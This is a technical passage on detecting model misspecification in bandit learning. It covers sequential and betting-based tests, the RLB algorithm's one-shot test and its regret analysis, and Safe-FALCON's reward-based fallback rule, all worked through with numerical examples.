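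Repeated tests make a false rejection more likely, even when each test uses fresh data. A learner that tests its model at the 5% level in each of 20 epochs has a $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$ chance of rejecting a true model at least once.

One cure is a spending schedule, which gives each test a smaller part of the budget than the one before. If the $m$-th test has a false rejection probability of at most $\delta/m^2$, the probability that any of them ever rejects an adequate model is at most

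$$\delta\Big(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots\Big)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\delta\approx1.64\,\delta<2\delta.$$

Starting with $\delta=0.03$ therefore keeps the total below 5%, however many tests the learner runs. This holds even if the tests share data, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Later tests need stronger evidence, but the increase is modest. With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold for a two-sided test rises from 2.0 standard errors at the first test to 3.8 at the twentieth and about 7.5 at the millionth. This has little effect on an epoch-based learner, because each epoch has about twice as much data as the last. The normal approximation is unreliable for such small probabilities, so proofs usually rely on inequalities that hold for any sample size. If the learner also tests several model classes, it has to divide the allowed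 error probability among them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) use $\delta/(6TM'^2)$ in their exploration rule, where $M'$ is the number of complexity levels among the classes.

### Betting against the model

The other solution replaces the sequence of separate tests with a running total of evidence that the learner can check at any time. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each observation before it arrives, at odds that are fair if the model is right. The gambler can't borrow, so the money never falls below zero. If the model is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the model.

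The gambler's fortune $M_t$ is called a test martingale, which means that it starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value if the model is right. Ville's inequality limits how high it is likely to go:

$$P\Big(\sup_t M_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha\Big)\le\alpha.$$

So if the learner rejects the model as soon as the fortune reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true model.

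Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 on every toss of a coin, and the gambler bets as if the probability were 0.6. Each head multiplies the fortune by $0.6/0.5=1.2$ and each tail by $0.4/0.5=0.8$. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1. If 60% of tosses come up heads, the fortune after 100 tosses is

$$1.2^{60}\times0.8^{40}\approx7.5.$$

The logarithm of the fortune grows by about 0.0201 per toss. Since $\log 20\approx3.00$, the fortune passes 20 at about toss 149. In general, the expected time to reach a threshold $b$ is about $\log b$ divided by the growth rate. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves this for likelihood ratios, with a correction of smaller order. An ordinary one-sided 5% test would reject at 60% heads with 68 tosses, but the analyst would have to fix that number in advance and look at the data only once.

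This kind of evidence can fall as well as rise. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the fortune is down to 0.13. The fortune can also fail to grow when the model is wrong, if the gambler bets badly. If the true probability of heads is 0.55, a gambler who bets as if it were 0.6 barely gains or loses over time, while one who bets at 0.55 reaches 20 after about 600 tosses. A gambler who bets everything on heads loses it all at the first tail and cannot recover, whatever the later tosses show. Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways to choose the bets when the right alternative is unknown. The gambler can estimate it from earlier observations, or divide the money among many alternatives and let the successful bets grow.

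The method suits adaptively collected data because each bet only has to be fair given everything that has already happened, including the learner's reasons for choosing an action. Suppose a line predicts a 0.25 chance of benefit from dose 2, and the test bets as if the true chance were 0.5. Each patient who benefits doubles the fortune, and each one who doesn't reduces it by a third. If the true chance is 0.8, the fortune takes about seven patients on dose 2 to reach 20. If only one patient in a hundred gets dose 2, that takes about 700 rounds, but the rule that picked those patients doesn't affect the guarantee.

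This rejects only one line, but to reject the whole class, the learner has to rule out every line. It can imagine a separate gambler betting against each line and use the smallest fortune as the evidence against the class. This smallest fortune is called an e-process, and Ville's inequality also applies to it. Bets on dose 2 won't rule out a line that passes through 0.8 at that dose, but bets on dose 1 or dose 3 will.

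Delayed outcomes complicate the test because the bets compound only if each result is known before the next bet. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that multiplying the results is not valid in general for forecasts more than one period ahead, and that one known correction greatly reduces the test's power. A clinic that sees patients every day but learns their outcomes a month later would have the same difficulty.

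Recent work has begun to apply these methods to fitted models. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) monitors the residuals of physical models and accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that they contain only noise. *GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) is closer to the bandit problem. It tests whether the difference in mean reward between two actions equals a given function of the context. Each observation yields an unbiased but noisy estimate of that difference. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the gaps between these estimates and the function, with more weight on contexts where earlier data suggest that the function is wrong. If the function is right, the sum has an expected value of zero even if the weights are poorly chosen.

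The guarantee in *GAAVI* is approximate and applies only after a minimum number of observations. It also requires a fixed, known policy that gives both actions at least a minimum probability in every context. A learner could meet these conditions within a long epoch, but not across epochs if its policy changes between them.

### Testing for truth and testing for harm

A test that checks whether the model is exactly true will reject every useful approximation once there is enough data. It will even reject a model fitted within a well-specified class, because the fitted parameters always contain some estimation error. The held-out comparison therefore includes a tolerance based on the estimation rate.

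In the clinic with benefits of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.30, the line is wrong but harmless. Dose 2 is only 0.02 above the midpoint, so the halfway statistic takes about 54,000 patients, split equally among the three doses, to reach five standard errors. Rejecting the line at that point is correct but gives the learner no reason to change its choice of dose.

To test for harm, the learner could check whether dose 2 is better than dose 3, which it now favours. Suppose it knows from long experience that dose 3 has a benefit of 0.30. It then bets on dose 2 as if that dose's benefit were 0.5, at odds that are fair for 0.30. In the original clinic, its fortune passes 20 after about nine patients on dose 2. In the clinic where dose 2 has a benefit of 0.27, the bets lose money on average, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is below 5%.

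The guarantee covers every true benefit up to 0.30, because the gambler has no advantage at any of these values. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) studies this effect more generally, for tests of a fitted model against a correction specified in advance. It describes a set of true distributions that differ from the model but keep the probability of accepting the correction within the original budget.

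With many actions and contexts, there are too many such comparisons to make individually, so practical tests for bandits use broader statistics. The tests differ in how directly they measure harm. The table gives their results in two cases. In the first, the harmless line, the learner keeps exploring and has plenty of data. In the second, the original clinic, the learner chose doses at random early on and now gives only dose 3.

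| What the test checks | Comparison | Harmless line, with exploration | Original clinic, only dose 3 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to held-out data | Model's error against a richer model's | Rejects eventually | Passes on current data |
| Accuracy in valuing policies | Predicted value against value from observed rewards | May reject | Cannot value other doses from current data |
| Shortfall of reward | Reward earned against an earlier policy's record | Passes | Rejects, since 0.30 is below 0.43 |

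A reward test like the one in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 2021 algorithm can therefore detect harm that doesn't appear in the model's current errors. But it needs an earlier period of higher reward for comparison. If the clinic had always given dose 3, the reward would match both the forecast and the past, and the test would detect nothing.

The policy-value test in the 2024 paper falls between testing whether a model is true and testing whether its errors do harm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish the bias of the reward model from the bias of the policy class, which is the reward lost by restricting the learner to policies that the model class can induce. In the clinic with the harmless line, the reward model has some bias but the policy class has none. They design the test to reject a model class after reward-model bias exceeds variance but before policy-class bias does. *Proportional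 Response* (2023) uses the test to check whether the learner is still in a "safe epoch", in which bias is at most a constant times variance. A wrong model can therefore pass while its bias is within that limit.

A learner that tests for harm still needs to explore. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to test whether an AI system scores above a required level on every sufficiently large group of inputs. The auditor can use earlier results to choose what to examine next, and the test sometimes reaches a conclusion with only 20 observations. One low-scoring group is enough to reject the system, but passing shows that the system is adequate only if the auditor's search would eventually have found such a group if one existed.

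## What do false rejections and missed errors add to regret?

When the test makes an error, the learner uses the wrong algorithm. The error therefore adds its probability times that algorithm's extra regret to the expected regret. This calculation is simplest when the learner tests once and never reconsiders. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan analyse such a learner, the Robust Linear Bandit (RLB), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*.

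### One test and one choice

RLB has a fixed set of $K$ actions with $d$ known features each. It chooses between OFUL, which is essentially LinUCB, and UCB, which ignores the features, estimates every action's mean separately and takes the action with the highest plausible mean. It proceeds as follows:

1. Sample $d+1$ of the actions, $k$ times each.
2. Fit a linear model to the results of the first $d$ actions, and use it to predict an interval for the mean reward of the last one.
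3. Compute a second interval from the rewards that the last action actually gave.
4. If the intervals overlap, play OFUL in all remaining rounds. If they don't, play UCB instead.

The test needs $d+1$ actions because a linear model with $d$ weights can usually match the averages of $d$ actions exactly, whatever those averages are, so a mismatch can first appear with the next action.

In the clinic, $d=2$, so the learner can fit a line to doses 1 and 3 and compare its prediction for dose 2 with the observed average, as in the earlier halfway comparison. Suppose the recorded averages equal the true benefits. With 50 patients on each dose, 95% intervals that are valid for any yes-or-no outcome run from 0.11 to 0.39 for the prediction and from 0.61 to 0.99 for the observation, so the learner drops the line. With ten patients on each dose, the intervals run from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.37 to 1. These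 overlap, so the learner keeps the wrong line permanently.

The halfway statistic usually rejected the line with ten patients per dose. Comparing intervals is a stricter test because the gap has to exceed the sum of their half-widths. RLB also widens both intervals by a factor of $\sqrt{\log k}$ so that extra sampling reduces false rejections as well as misses. With that factor, the clinic needs about 78 patients per dose before the intervals separate.

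### Regret by outcome

Let $\delta_1$ be the probability of a false rejection, $\delta_2+\beta$ the probability of a miss, and $h$ the reward that OFUL loses per round when it relies on a harmfully wrong model. Without constants and logarithms, the regret bound for RLB is a sum over the outcomes of the test. If the linear model is right,

$$R_T\ \le\ (d+1)k+(1-\delta_1)\,d\sqrt T+\delta_1\sqrt{KT},$$

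and if it is wrong,

$$R_T\ \le\ (d+1)k+(1-\delta_2-\beta)\sqrt{KT}+(\delta_2+\beta)\,hT.$$

The first term in each line is the regret due to sampling. OFUL's bound of $d\sqrt T$ is larger than the $\sqrt{dT}$ of the elimination algorithm described earlier, but it holds for action sets of any size.

Take a million rounds, $d=10$, $K=1{,}000$ and a harm of 0.1 a round. Apart from sampling, the four outcomes then cost:

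| | Learner plays OFUL | Learner plays UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model is right | 10,000 | 31,600 (false rejection) |
| Linear model is harmfully wrong | 100,000 (miss) | 31,600 |

A false rejection adds about 21,600 to the regret of the right choice, and a miss adds about 68,400. To keep the average increase from either error to at most 10%, the probability of each must stay below about 4.6%. The two limits are equal only because the three regret values involved happen to increase by the same factor at each step.

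Over 100 million rounds, the limit on false rejections is still 4.6%, since $d\sqrt T$ and $\sqrt{KT}$ grow at the same rate. The limit on misses falls to 0.33%, because the regret from a miss grows linearly in $T$ when the learner can't revise its choice. If the learner tested again after 10,000 rounds and then switched, the wrong model would have added 1,000 to its regret, instead of 100,000 after 1 million rounds.

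These figures are meant to show proportions, not to forecast regret. Ghosh and colleagues write the UCB term as $49\sqrt{KT}$, which is about 1.5 million here. That is more than the learner could lose in a million rounds if it lost at most one unit per round. The constant comes from the bound for MOSS, a refinement of UCB. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) points out that plain UCB has an additional factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ in the worst case.

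A false rejection also doesn't raise the regret bound when $K$ is smaller than $d^2$, because UCB then has the lower bound even if the model is right. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) summarises RLB's regret as $\min(\sqrt K,d)\sqrt T$. But RLB doesn't compare $K$ with $d^2$, so on a linear problem it would keep OFUL even where UCB's bound is lower. A learner could make that comparison before it collects any data, and skip the test if using the features wouldn't lower the bound.

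The second line of the bound also assumes that a wrong model does harm. In Banerjee and Gopalan's two-action example, the model always predicts that the first action's reward is three times the second's. If the true rewards are 20 and 3, RLB would predict 6.7 for the second action, observe 3 and reject the model, even though the model ranks the actions correctly. In a problem with many actions, rejecting such a harmless model would add as much regret as a false rejection.

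### How much sampling is worth its cost?

More sampling reduces both error probabilities, but the learner pays for it in every case. Suppose that a wrong model misses the last action by 0.2, that a single reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the model's prediction is as precise as the direct average. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner reject when the gap between the two exceeds 0.1, and let every sampling round cost a full unit of reward. With the million-round problem, and leaving $\beta$ aside for now, the totals are:

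| $k$ | Sampling rounds, $11k$ | False rejection | Miss | Expected regret, model right | Expected regret, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 550 | 32% | 16% | 17,400 | 43,000 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 16% | 7.9% | 14,500 | 38,100 |
| 200 | 2,200 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 13,200 | 35,400 |
| 400 | 4,400 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 14,500 | 36,200 |
| 800 | 8,800 | 0.006% | 0.003% | 18,800 | 40,400 |

Of these options, 200 samples per action is the best whether or not the model is right. Going from 200 to 400 nearly eliminates errors, but the extra 2,200 rounds add more regret than they save by preventing errors. So the learner should accept an error rate of a few percent here, even with a horizon of a million rounds.

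The required sample grows with the inverse square of the deviation. If the wrong model missed the last action by only 0.05, the learner would need 16 times as many observations for the same error rates, or 35,200 rounds instead of 2,200. That is more than UCB's entire regret of 31,600, so if the learner has to detect deviations this small, it would do better to play UCB from the start. Ignoring them isn't necessarily safe either, because a linear fit can turn a small error into a larger loss. The size of the deviation is also unknown when the learner chooses $k$.

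Ghosh and colleagues state that both error probabilities fall exponentially in $k$. The probability of a missed error, $\delta_2$, does so once the intervals are narrow compared with the deviation. In their formula, the probability of a false rejection falls more slowly, because the intervals narrow as $k$ grows, leaving less room for chance differences.

They also suggest a sampling phase of $\log T$ rounds. When $T$ is a million, this is about 14 rounds, or little more than one observation for each of the 11 actions, so the suggestion is reasonable only as a growth rate. The learner needs $\delta_2$ to fall like $1/\sqrt T$ to keep the miss term of order $\sqrt{KT}$, and with exponential decay this takes a number of samples proportional to $\log T$.

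### The misses that sampling does not prevent

The other part of the miss probability, $\beta$, comes from the choice of actions to sample. RLB's guarantee requires the deviation from linearity to be "non-sparse", which means that if the learner picks $d+1$ actions at random and fits a linear model exactly to the true means of $d$ of them, its prediction for the remaining action is off by at least $l$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. With probability up to $\beta$, the sampled actions look linear even though the full set isn't. Sampling those same actions again then only makes the learner more confident in the wrong model.

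If one action in 1,000 deviates, a random sample of 11 includes it only 1.1% of the time, so $\beta$ is about 0.99. About 340 of the 1,000 actions would have to deviate to bring $\beta$ down to 0.01, assuming their deviations don't cancel. Ghosh and colleagues have in mind cases like measurement error in the features, which moves nearly every action off the linear model.

They argue that the learner can make the probability of a miss arbitrarily small through its choice of $k$, since $\beta$ is typically close to zero. But close to zero isn't enough over a long horizon. With $\beta=0.01$ and a harm of 0.1 a round, the term $\beta hT$ is 1,000 after a million rounds, which is small next to UCB's 31,600. The two become equal when

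$$\beta hT=\sqrt{KT},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad T=\frac{K}{\beta^2h^2}=10^9.$$

After that, the bound is effectively linear in $T$, no matter how large $k$ was. When the model is wrong, RLB matches UCB's growth rate only if $\beta$ is zero or falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$.

Testing more actions would reduce the chance of missing an error. If 100 of the 1,000 actions deviate, a random sample of 11 contains none of them 31% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of 50. The learner would have to collect more observations and divide its error budget among more comparisons. Testing a larger sample makes sense when a sizeable share of the actions deviate, but it is a poor way to find a single deviating action.

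### A single deviating action

Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on every linear problem must have regret linear in $T$ on some problem where just one action deviates from the linear model. The result covers every rule for deciding when to drop the model, including rules that test continuously, so a better test would not remove this limitation.

The proof starts from a linear problem with about $\sqrt T$ actions, one of which is far better than the rest. Each trial of any other action adds almost 1 to the regret, so a learner that keeps its regret near $d\sqrt T$ can make only about $d\sqrt T$ such trials. That averages about $d$ trials per action, so at least one action gets about $d$ or fewer. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, there are about 1,000 actions, and at least one is tried at most about ten times. A longer horizon doesn't raise this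 limit, because the number of actions grows too.

If the true reward of this neglected action were raised until it was the best, with everything else unchanged, the learner could notice the change only by trying the action. Because rewards are noisy, a few trials may look the same as before, with a probability that may be small but doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. When that happens, the learner keeps choosing the formerly best action and loses a fixed amount in nearly every round.

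The theorem uses a different problem for each horizon, so it doesn't imply that a learner with a fixed number of actions will have linear regret forever. Over 100 million rounds, the same 1,000 actions would share a regret budget of 100,000. Even if each trial added a full unit of regret, that would allow about 100 trials per action, which would usually reveal a large deviation. The blind spot is a problem when the learner has many actions relative to the number of rounds.

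When deviations are smaller, each trial that looks for them adds less regret, but they are harder to detect. Suppose the inferior actions are each 0.1 below the best one and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A regret budget of 10,000 now allows 100,000 trials, or 100 for each action. Telling whether an action is 0.1 below the best or 0.1 above it also takes on the order of $1/0.1^2=100$ trials. A deviation of this size is therefore at the edge of what the learner can detect, and overlooking it adds 0.1 to regret each round, or 100,000 in total.

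Lattimore proves a general version of this trade-off for bandits without features. If a learner keeps its worst-case regret relative to one favoured action down to $B$, its worst-case regret relative to some other action is at least of order $TK/B$. Setting $B$ to 10,000 again gives 100,000 for the other action, and raising $B$ to 20,000 lowers that figure to 50,000. The two are equal at about 31,600, which is the regret of a learner that favours no action. Lattimore contrasts this with prediction problems where the learner sees the reward of every action in every round and can have constant regret relative to one action while losing little relative to the others. The trade-off is much harsher in a bandit problem because the learner has to give up reward each time it tries another action.

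*Causal Bandits* (2024) contains a similar theorem for learners that try to exploit a helpful causal structure. If regret is at most $R_1$ on problems with the structure and at most $R_2$ on all problems, then either $R_2$ is linear in $T$ or the product $R_1R_2$ is at least of order $KT$. If $R_1 = d\sqrt T$, the smallest possible $R_2$ is of order $(K/d)\sqrt T$, which is again 100,000 in the example. RLB's guarantee can be as low as 31,600 on wrong models only because it excludes sparse deviations.

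OFUL on its own can fail to cope with non-sparse deviations, as an example from Ghosh and colleagues shows. Two actions have single features of 1 and 2, and their true rewards are −0.5 and 0.5. If OFUL happens to play the first action for long enough at the start, it learns a weight of about −0.5, predicts −1 for the second action and then avoids it. RLB samples both actions before it commits to either, so it would detect the discrepancy of 1.5.

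### The experiments

In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues with 1,000 actions and 20 features, RLB spent 1,050 rounds sampling 21 actions 50 times each. When the rewards were linear, RLB's regret was higher than OFUL's during sampling and then grew at the same rate. When the rewards weren't linear, RLB followed UCB and avoided OFUL's high regret.

This test was easy because every action in the nonlinear case deviated by more than 2, while the rewards were between 0 and 1 and the noise parameter was 0.1. The paper gives an error probability of 0.0001 for both false rejections and misses, but 1,000 runs can't measure a rate that low, since a single error would give a rate of 0.001.

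The second experiment used real data from the Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge, in which users rate documents from 0 to 4. Each action was one of 500 clusters formed from 20,000 records, with 50 features and the cluster's average rating as the reward. A linear regression had an average error of 0.15 and a largest error of 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With $k=70$, RLB spent 3,570 rounds on sampling and then correctly chose UCB. With $k=10$, sampling took only 510 rounds, but the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, so RLB kept OFUL and had high regret. With 800 clusters, $k=10$ was again too small, but $k=50$ was enough.

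The Yahoo data support the claim that real rewards can be far enough from linear to hurt OFUL. They give weaker support for testing, because $K$ is well below $d^2=2{,}500$ in both versions. A learner comparing only the regret bounds would have chosen UCB without thousands of rounds of testing.

The failure with $k=10$ also depends on RLB's rule of keeping the linear model when the data are inconclusive, so a learner that samples too little tends to make the error that adds more regret. In the million-round example, if the model has probability $p$ of being harmfully wrong and the data are uninformative, keeping it adds $68{,}400\,p$ to expected regret and dropping it adds $21{,}600\,(1-p)$. Keeping it is better only if $p$ is below 24%. Over 100 million rounds, that threshold falls to about 2%.

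## How does a learner that works in epochs test its model and fall back?

RLB tests its model once and never revisits the result. A learner that refits at the end of every epoch can keep testing for as long as it runs, and can return to an earlier policy when a new one does worse. Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed such a learner, Safe-FALCON, in their 2021 paper to fix the failure they had seen in FALCON+, the variant of FALCON that they simulated on the two-action problem.

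### Good epochs spoil the next fit

FALCON fits each new model to all the data so far. FALCON+ uses only the data from the latest epoch, because the regression guarantee that Simchi-Levi and Xu assume for it requires independent observations. In FALCON+, one epoch of lopsided data therefore determines the entire next model.

The first action's mean reward jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0.5$. If the data come from random choices, the best-fitting line for this action is $-0.25+1.5x$. The line crosses the second action's constant mean reward of 0.5 at the jump, so a learner that follows it earns the maximum average of 0.75 a round.

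For about the first seven epochs, FALCON+ chooses actions almost at random, and its fitted lines stay close to this one. Around the eighth epoch it starts to follow the line closely, and its reward approaches 0.75. But fitting a line to data from a nearly optimal policy gives the nearly flat line described earlier, so in the ninth epoch the learner takes the first action almost everywhere and earns about 0.5. This gives it data on the first action at low contexts again, so it starts the tenth epoch with a good line.

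The cycle then repeats with longer epochs and a more confident learner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the eventual rise in average regret to this confidence. The learner ignores misspecification, so it underestimates its model's uncertainty in contexts where it has to extrapolate.

Epsilon-FALCON, an earlier algorithm that Krishnamurthy and colleagues published in 2020, tries to prevent the bad fits directly. It chooses actions uniformly at random for a fixed share of every epoch, and it accepts a new model only if that model fits the data from those random choices almost as well as the best one in the class. A flat line at 1 would fail because it is wrong by 1 in every context below 0.5. However, the learner has to know the approximate size of the misspecification in advance, and it keeps losing reward on the random choices. With two actions and an average error of 0.1, misspecification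 can add about 0.21 per round to Epsilon-FALCON's regret bound, ignoring constants, compared with 0.14 for Safe-FALCON.

### Inverse-gap weighting

FALCON+ and Safe-FALCON keep FALCON's exploration rule, which Foster and Rakhlin call inverse-gap weighting. An action that looks worse than the best one by a gap $g$ gets probability $1/(K+\gamma g)$. With two actions and $g=0.2$, the worse-looking action gets 25% of the rounds at $\gamma=10$, 4.5% at $\gamma=100$ and 0.5% at $\gamma=1{,}000$.

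To see how large $\gamma$ can safely be, consider how well the model predicts the value of some policy $\pi$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average over contexts of $1/p(\pi(x)\mid x)$, which is large if the learner rarely takes the actions that $\pi$ would take. Then

$$|\text{predicted value}-\text{true value}|\ \le\ \sqrt{V(\pi)\cdot\mathbb E_p\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]},\qquad V(\pi)\ \le\ K+\gamma\cdot(\text{predicted regret of }\pi).$$

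The predictions are therefore accurate for policies that look good. They can be much less accurate for policies that look bad, but the learner still tries those policies' actions often enough to limit how much those policies can outperform their predictions.

Simchi-Levi and Xu turn this into a regret bound by induction over epochs. They show that every policy's true regret is at most twice its predicted regret plus $5.15K/\gamma$. Since the learner's own policy has a predicted regret of at most $K/\gamma$, its true regret is at most $7.15K/\gamma$ per round. Qin and Zhang prove a similar comparison that holds in each context rather than on average over contexts.

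The induction works only if the model's mean squared error is at most $K/(4\gamma^2)$. A learner with a well-specified class knows that this error is at most the estimation rate $\xi$, so FALCON+ sets $\gamma=\tfrac12\sqrt{K/\xi}$. Safe-FALCON uses a value smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$:

$$\gamma_m=\sqrt{\frac{K}{8\,\xi(n_{m-1})}},$$

where $n_{m-1}$ is the number of rounds in the previous epoch, which supplied the data for the current model. With this choice, the induction still works when the mean squared error is $2\xi$. The learner can therefore tolerate a squared bias as large as the estimation rate, in return for exploring slightly more.

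This would be enough if the size of the class's error were also known. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that FALCON+ needs only a correct upper bound on the squared error, so if $\varepsilon$ is known, the learner can add $\varepsilon^2$ to the estimation rate, which makes $\gamma$ level off as it should. But $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown. Foster and colleagues therefore run copies of an algorithm with different guesses of the error under a master algorithm, while Safe-FALCON runs a single copy and monitors its rewards.

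### The last harmless epoch

Let $m^*$ be the last epoch in which $B$, the squared misspecification error, is no larger than the estimation rate for that epoch's data:

$$m^*=\max\{m: B\le\xi(n_m)\}.$$

In epoch $m^*+1$, the learner uses the model fitted on data from epoch $m^*$. That model has a mean squared error of at most $B+\xi\le2\xi$, so the analysis of FALCON+ covers every epoch up to and including $m^*+1$.

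Suppose that $\xi(n)=10/n$ and $B=0.01$. The two are equal at $n=1{,}000$, so epochs of up to 1,000 rounds are harmless. If epoch $m$ ends at round $2^m$, epoch 10 has 512 rounds and epoch 11 has 1,024, which makes $m^*=10$. With two actions, the learner's position develops as follows:

| Epoch | Rounds behind its model | $\gamma$ | Squared error that $\gamma$ allows for, $2\xi$ | Squared error the model may have, $B+\xi$ |
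|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| 11 | 512 | 3.6 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 5.1 | 0.0195 | 0.0198 |
| 14 | 4,096 | 10.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0124 |
| 20 | 262,144 | 81 | 0.00008 | 0.0100 |

The possible error first exceeds the allowance in epoch 12, and only slightly. By epoch 20 it can be about 130 times the allowance. The learner may still do well in these later epochs, but its original guarantee no longer applies.

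A learner that knew $m^*$ could stop updating after epoch $m^*+1$ and keep that epoch's policy. This policy would lose at most $7.15K/\gamma$ a round, which is of order $\sqrt{KB}$ because the estimation rate behind it is still close to $B$. The learner doesn't know $B$, however, so it has to infer from its rewards that it has updated past epoch $m^*+1$.

### The test

At the end of each epoch, Safe-FALCON calculates how much reward it can be confident that epoch's policy earns:

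$$l'_m=\bar r_m-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m^2/\delta')}{2n_m}}.$$

Here $\bar r_m$ is the average reward in epoch $m$ and $\delta'$ is a small part of the error budget. The term after the minus sign allows for chance and is smaller for longer epochs. Let $l_{m-1}$ be the highest guaranteed reward from the epochs before epoch $m$. Some past policy earns at least this much, so the best policy does too.

The learner then adds up all its rewards since the first round and checks that the total is at least

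$$L_t=t\,l_{m-1}-\tau_1-\sqrt{2t\ln\frac{\lceil m+\log_2\tau_1\rceil^3}{\delta'}}-20.3\sum_{i=\tau_2}^{t}\sqrt{K\,\xi_i}.$$

The first term is what the learner would earn if it received the guaranteed reward in every round. The term $\tau_1$ is the length of the first epoch, in which the learner has no model and may lose up to 1 a round. The square root allows for noise. In the final sum, $\xi_i$ is the estimation rate for the model used in round $i$, and the sum is the regret the learner could have with a well-specified class. The factor 20.3 comes from substituting Safe-FALCON's $\gamma$ into $7.15K/\gamma$.

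If the total is below $L_t$, learning and bad luck can't plausibly explain the shortfall, so the learner rejects the model. From then on it uses the policy from the past epoch with the highest guaranteed reward. It never updates this policy or returns to its model.

The learner runs the test after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of each epoch, and again at the end. An epoch of 524,288 rounds has only 20 checks. The cubed term in $L_t$ is a spending schedule like those described earlier, which keeps the total probability of error within the budget. Because the policy is fixed within an epoch, waiting for the number of rounds to double at most roughly doubles the loss from that policy.

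The test requires no extra exploration because it uses rewards that the learner collects anyway. But its allowances are large enough to delay rejection. With two actions and $\xi(n)=10/n$, the final sum exceeds the number of rounds until about round 90,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $L_t$ is negative until then and the learner can't reject any model. The table shows that the original guarantee lapses much earlier, at round 2,049.

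Krishnamurthy and colleagues also suggest comparing the average reward within the current epoch with $l_{m-1}$, minus allowances for that epoch alone. This usually detects a sudden drop much sooner. Suppose an earlier epoch guarantees a reward of 0.74, the policy in epoch 20 earns only 0.5, and the error budget is 5%. The allowance for learning is then 0.18 a round, and the learner almost certainly detects the drop by its check after 16,384 rounds, about 3% of the way through the epoch. If it used only the cumulative test and had earned 0.74 in every earlier round, it would need more than two million rounds at 0.5 to reject, because the higher earlier rewards and the large allowances for early epochs would offset the drop.

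### Why the learner can afford to miss

The proof shows that regret stays within the same bound whether or not the learner rejects its model. There are three cases.

**The test is unlikely to reject the model up to epoch $m^*+1$.** In these epochs, the learner's expected regret is no larger than the allowance for regret in $L_t$, so its total reward can fall below $L_t$ only if the noise exceeds the allowance for noise. With high probability, the noise never does. If the class is well-specified, $B=0$ and there is no last harmless epoch, so the argument covers every round, and the probability of a false rejection is at most the error budget $\delta$, however long the learner runs.

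Stopping an epoch early could bias its data, because the learner is more likely to stop after a run of low rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which the environment draws all of the epoch's data in advance, fits the next model to them, and reveals the observations one at a time. If the learner stops early, it doesn't see the remaining observations. The full data set is still an independent sample, so the regression guarantee holds.

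If the test rejects the model after epoch $m^*+1$ has ended, the learner already has a complete record of that epoch, whose policy loses at most order $\sqrt{KB}$ a round. The learner may fall back on another epoch's policy only if that policy has at least as high a guaranteed reward. So even without identifying $m^*$, the learner falls back on a policy that loses at most order $\sqrt{KB}$ a round, including the margin for noise in the guarantee.

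**The test never rejects, even though the learner is past epoch $m^*+1$.** The guaranteed reward $l_{m-1}$ is now within order $\sqrt{KB}$ of what the best policy earns. Passing the test means that the learner's total reward is at least $t\,l_{m-1}$ minus the allowances for learning and noise. So its regret is at most order $\sqrt{KB}$ a round plus those allowances. This bound follows from the test result and requires no assumption about the current model. The model could be badly wrong, but larger regret would have brought the total reward below $L_t$.

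The last case is the main improvement over RLB because Safe-FALCON's bound has no separate term for misses. A model that passes one check can still fail the next, and the loss between checks changes only the constant in the bound.

The bound depends on the probability of a false rejection mainly through logarithms. In epoch 20, reducing the error budget from 5% to one in a million widens the noise allowance in $L_t$ by only about a third. The learner can therefore choose a very small budget, which matters because a false rejection is permanent. However, the estimation rate usually grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ too, so a smaller budget leads to more exploration and slower detection.

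### The bound and its limits

Together, the three cases give the main theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out constants, Safe-FALCON's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{KB}\,T+\sqrt K\sum_{t=\tau_1+1}^{T}\sqrt{\xi_t}.$$

The second term is the regret bound of FALCON+ with a well-specified class, which for a linear class is about $\sqrt{KdT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term has the same form as the regret due to misspecification for a learner that knows its model's error. By this measure, having to detect misspecification from rewards worsens the bound by only a constant factor. Using one copy of the algorithm also saves a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$ compared with running a master algorithm over many guesses of the error.

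The theorem's constants make its bound much weaker. In the example with $B=0.01$ and two actions, $\sqrt{KB}$ is 0.14 a round, but multiplying it by 20.3 gives 2.9, and no learner can lose more than 1 a round. With two actions, this constant alone makes the bound uninformative unless $\sqrt B$ is below about 0.035. Even without the constants, the theorem guarantees little for the problem that motivated it, where $B=0.0625$. There, $\sqrt{KB}$ is about 0.35 a round, while FALCON+ loses only about 0.25 a round in its bad epochs. The theorem is more useful for showing how regret grows with $K$, $B$ and $T$ than for predicting its size.

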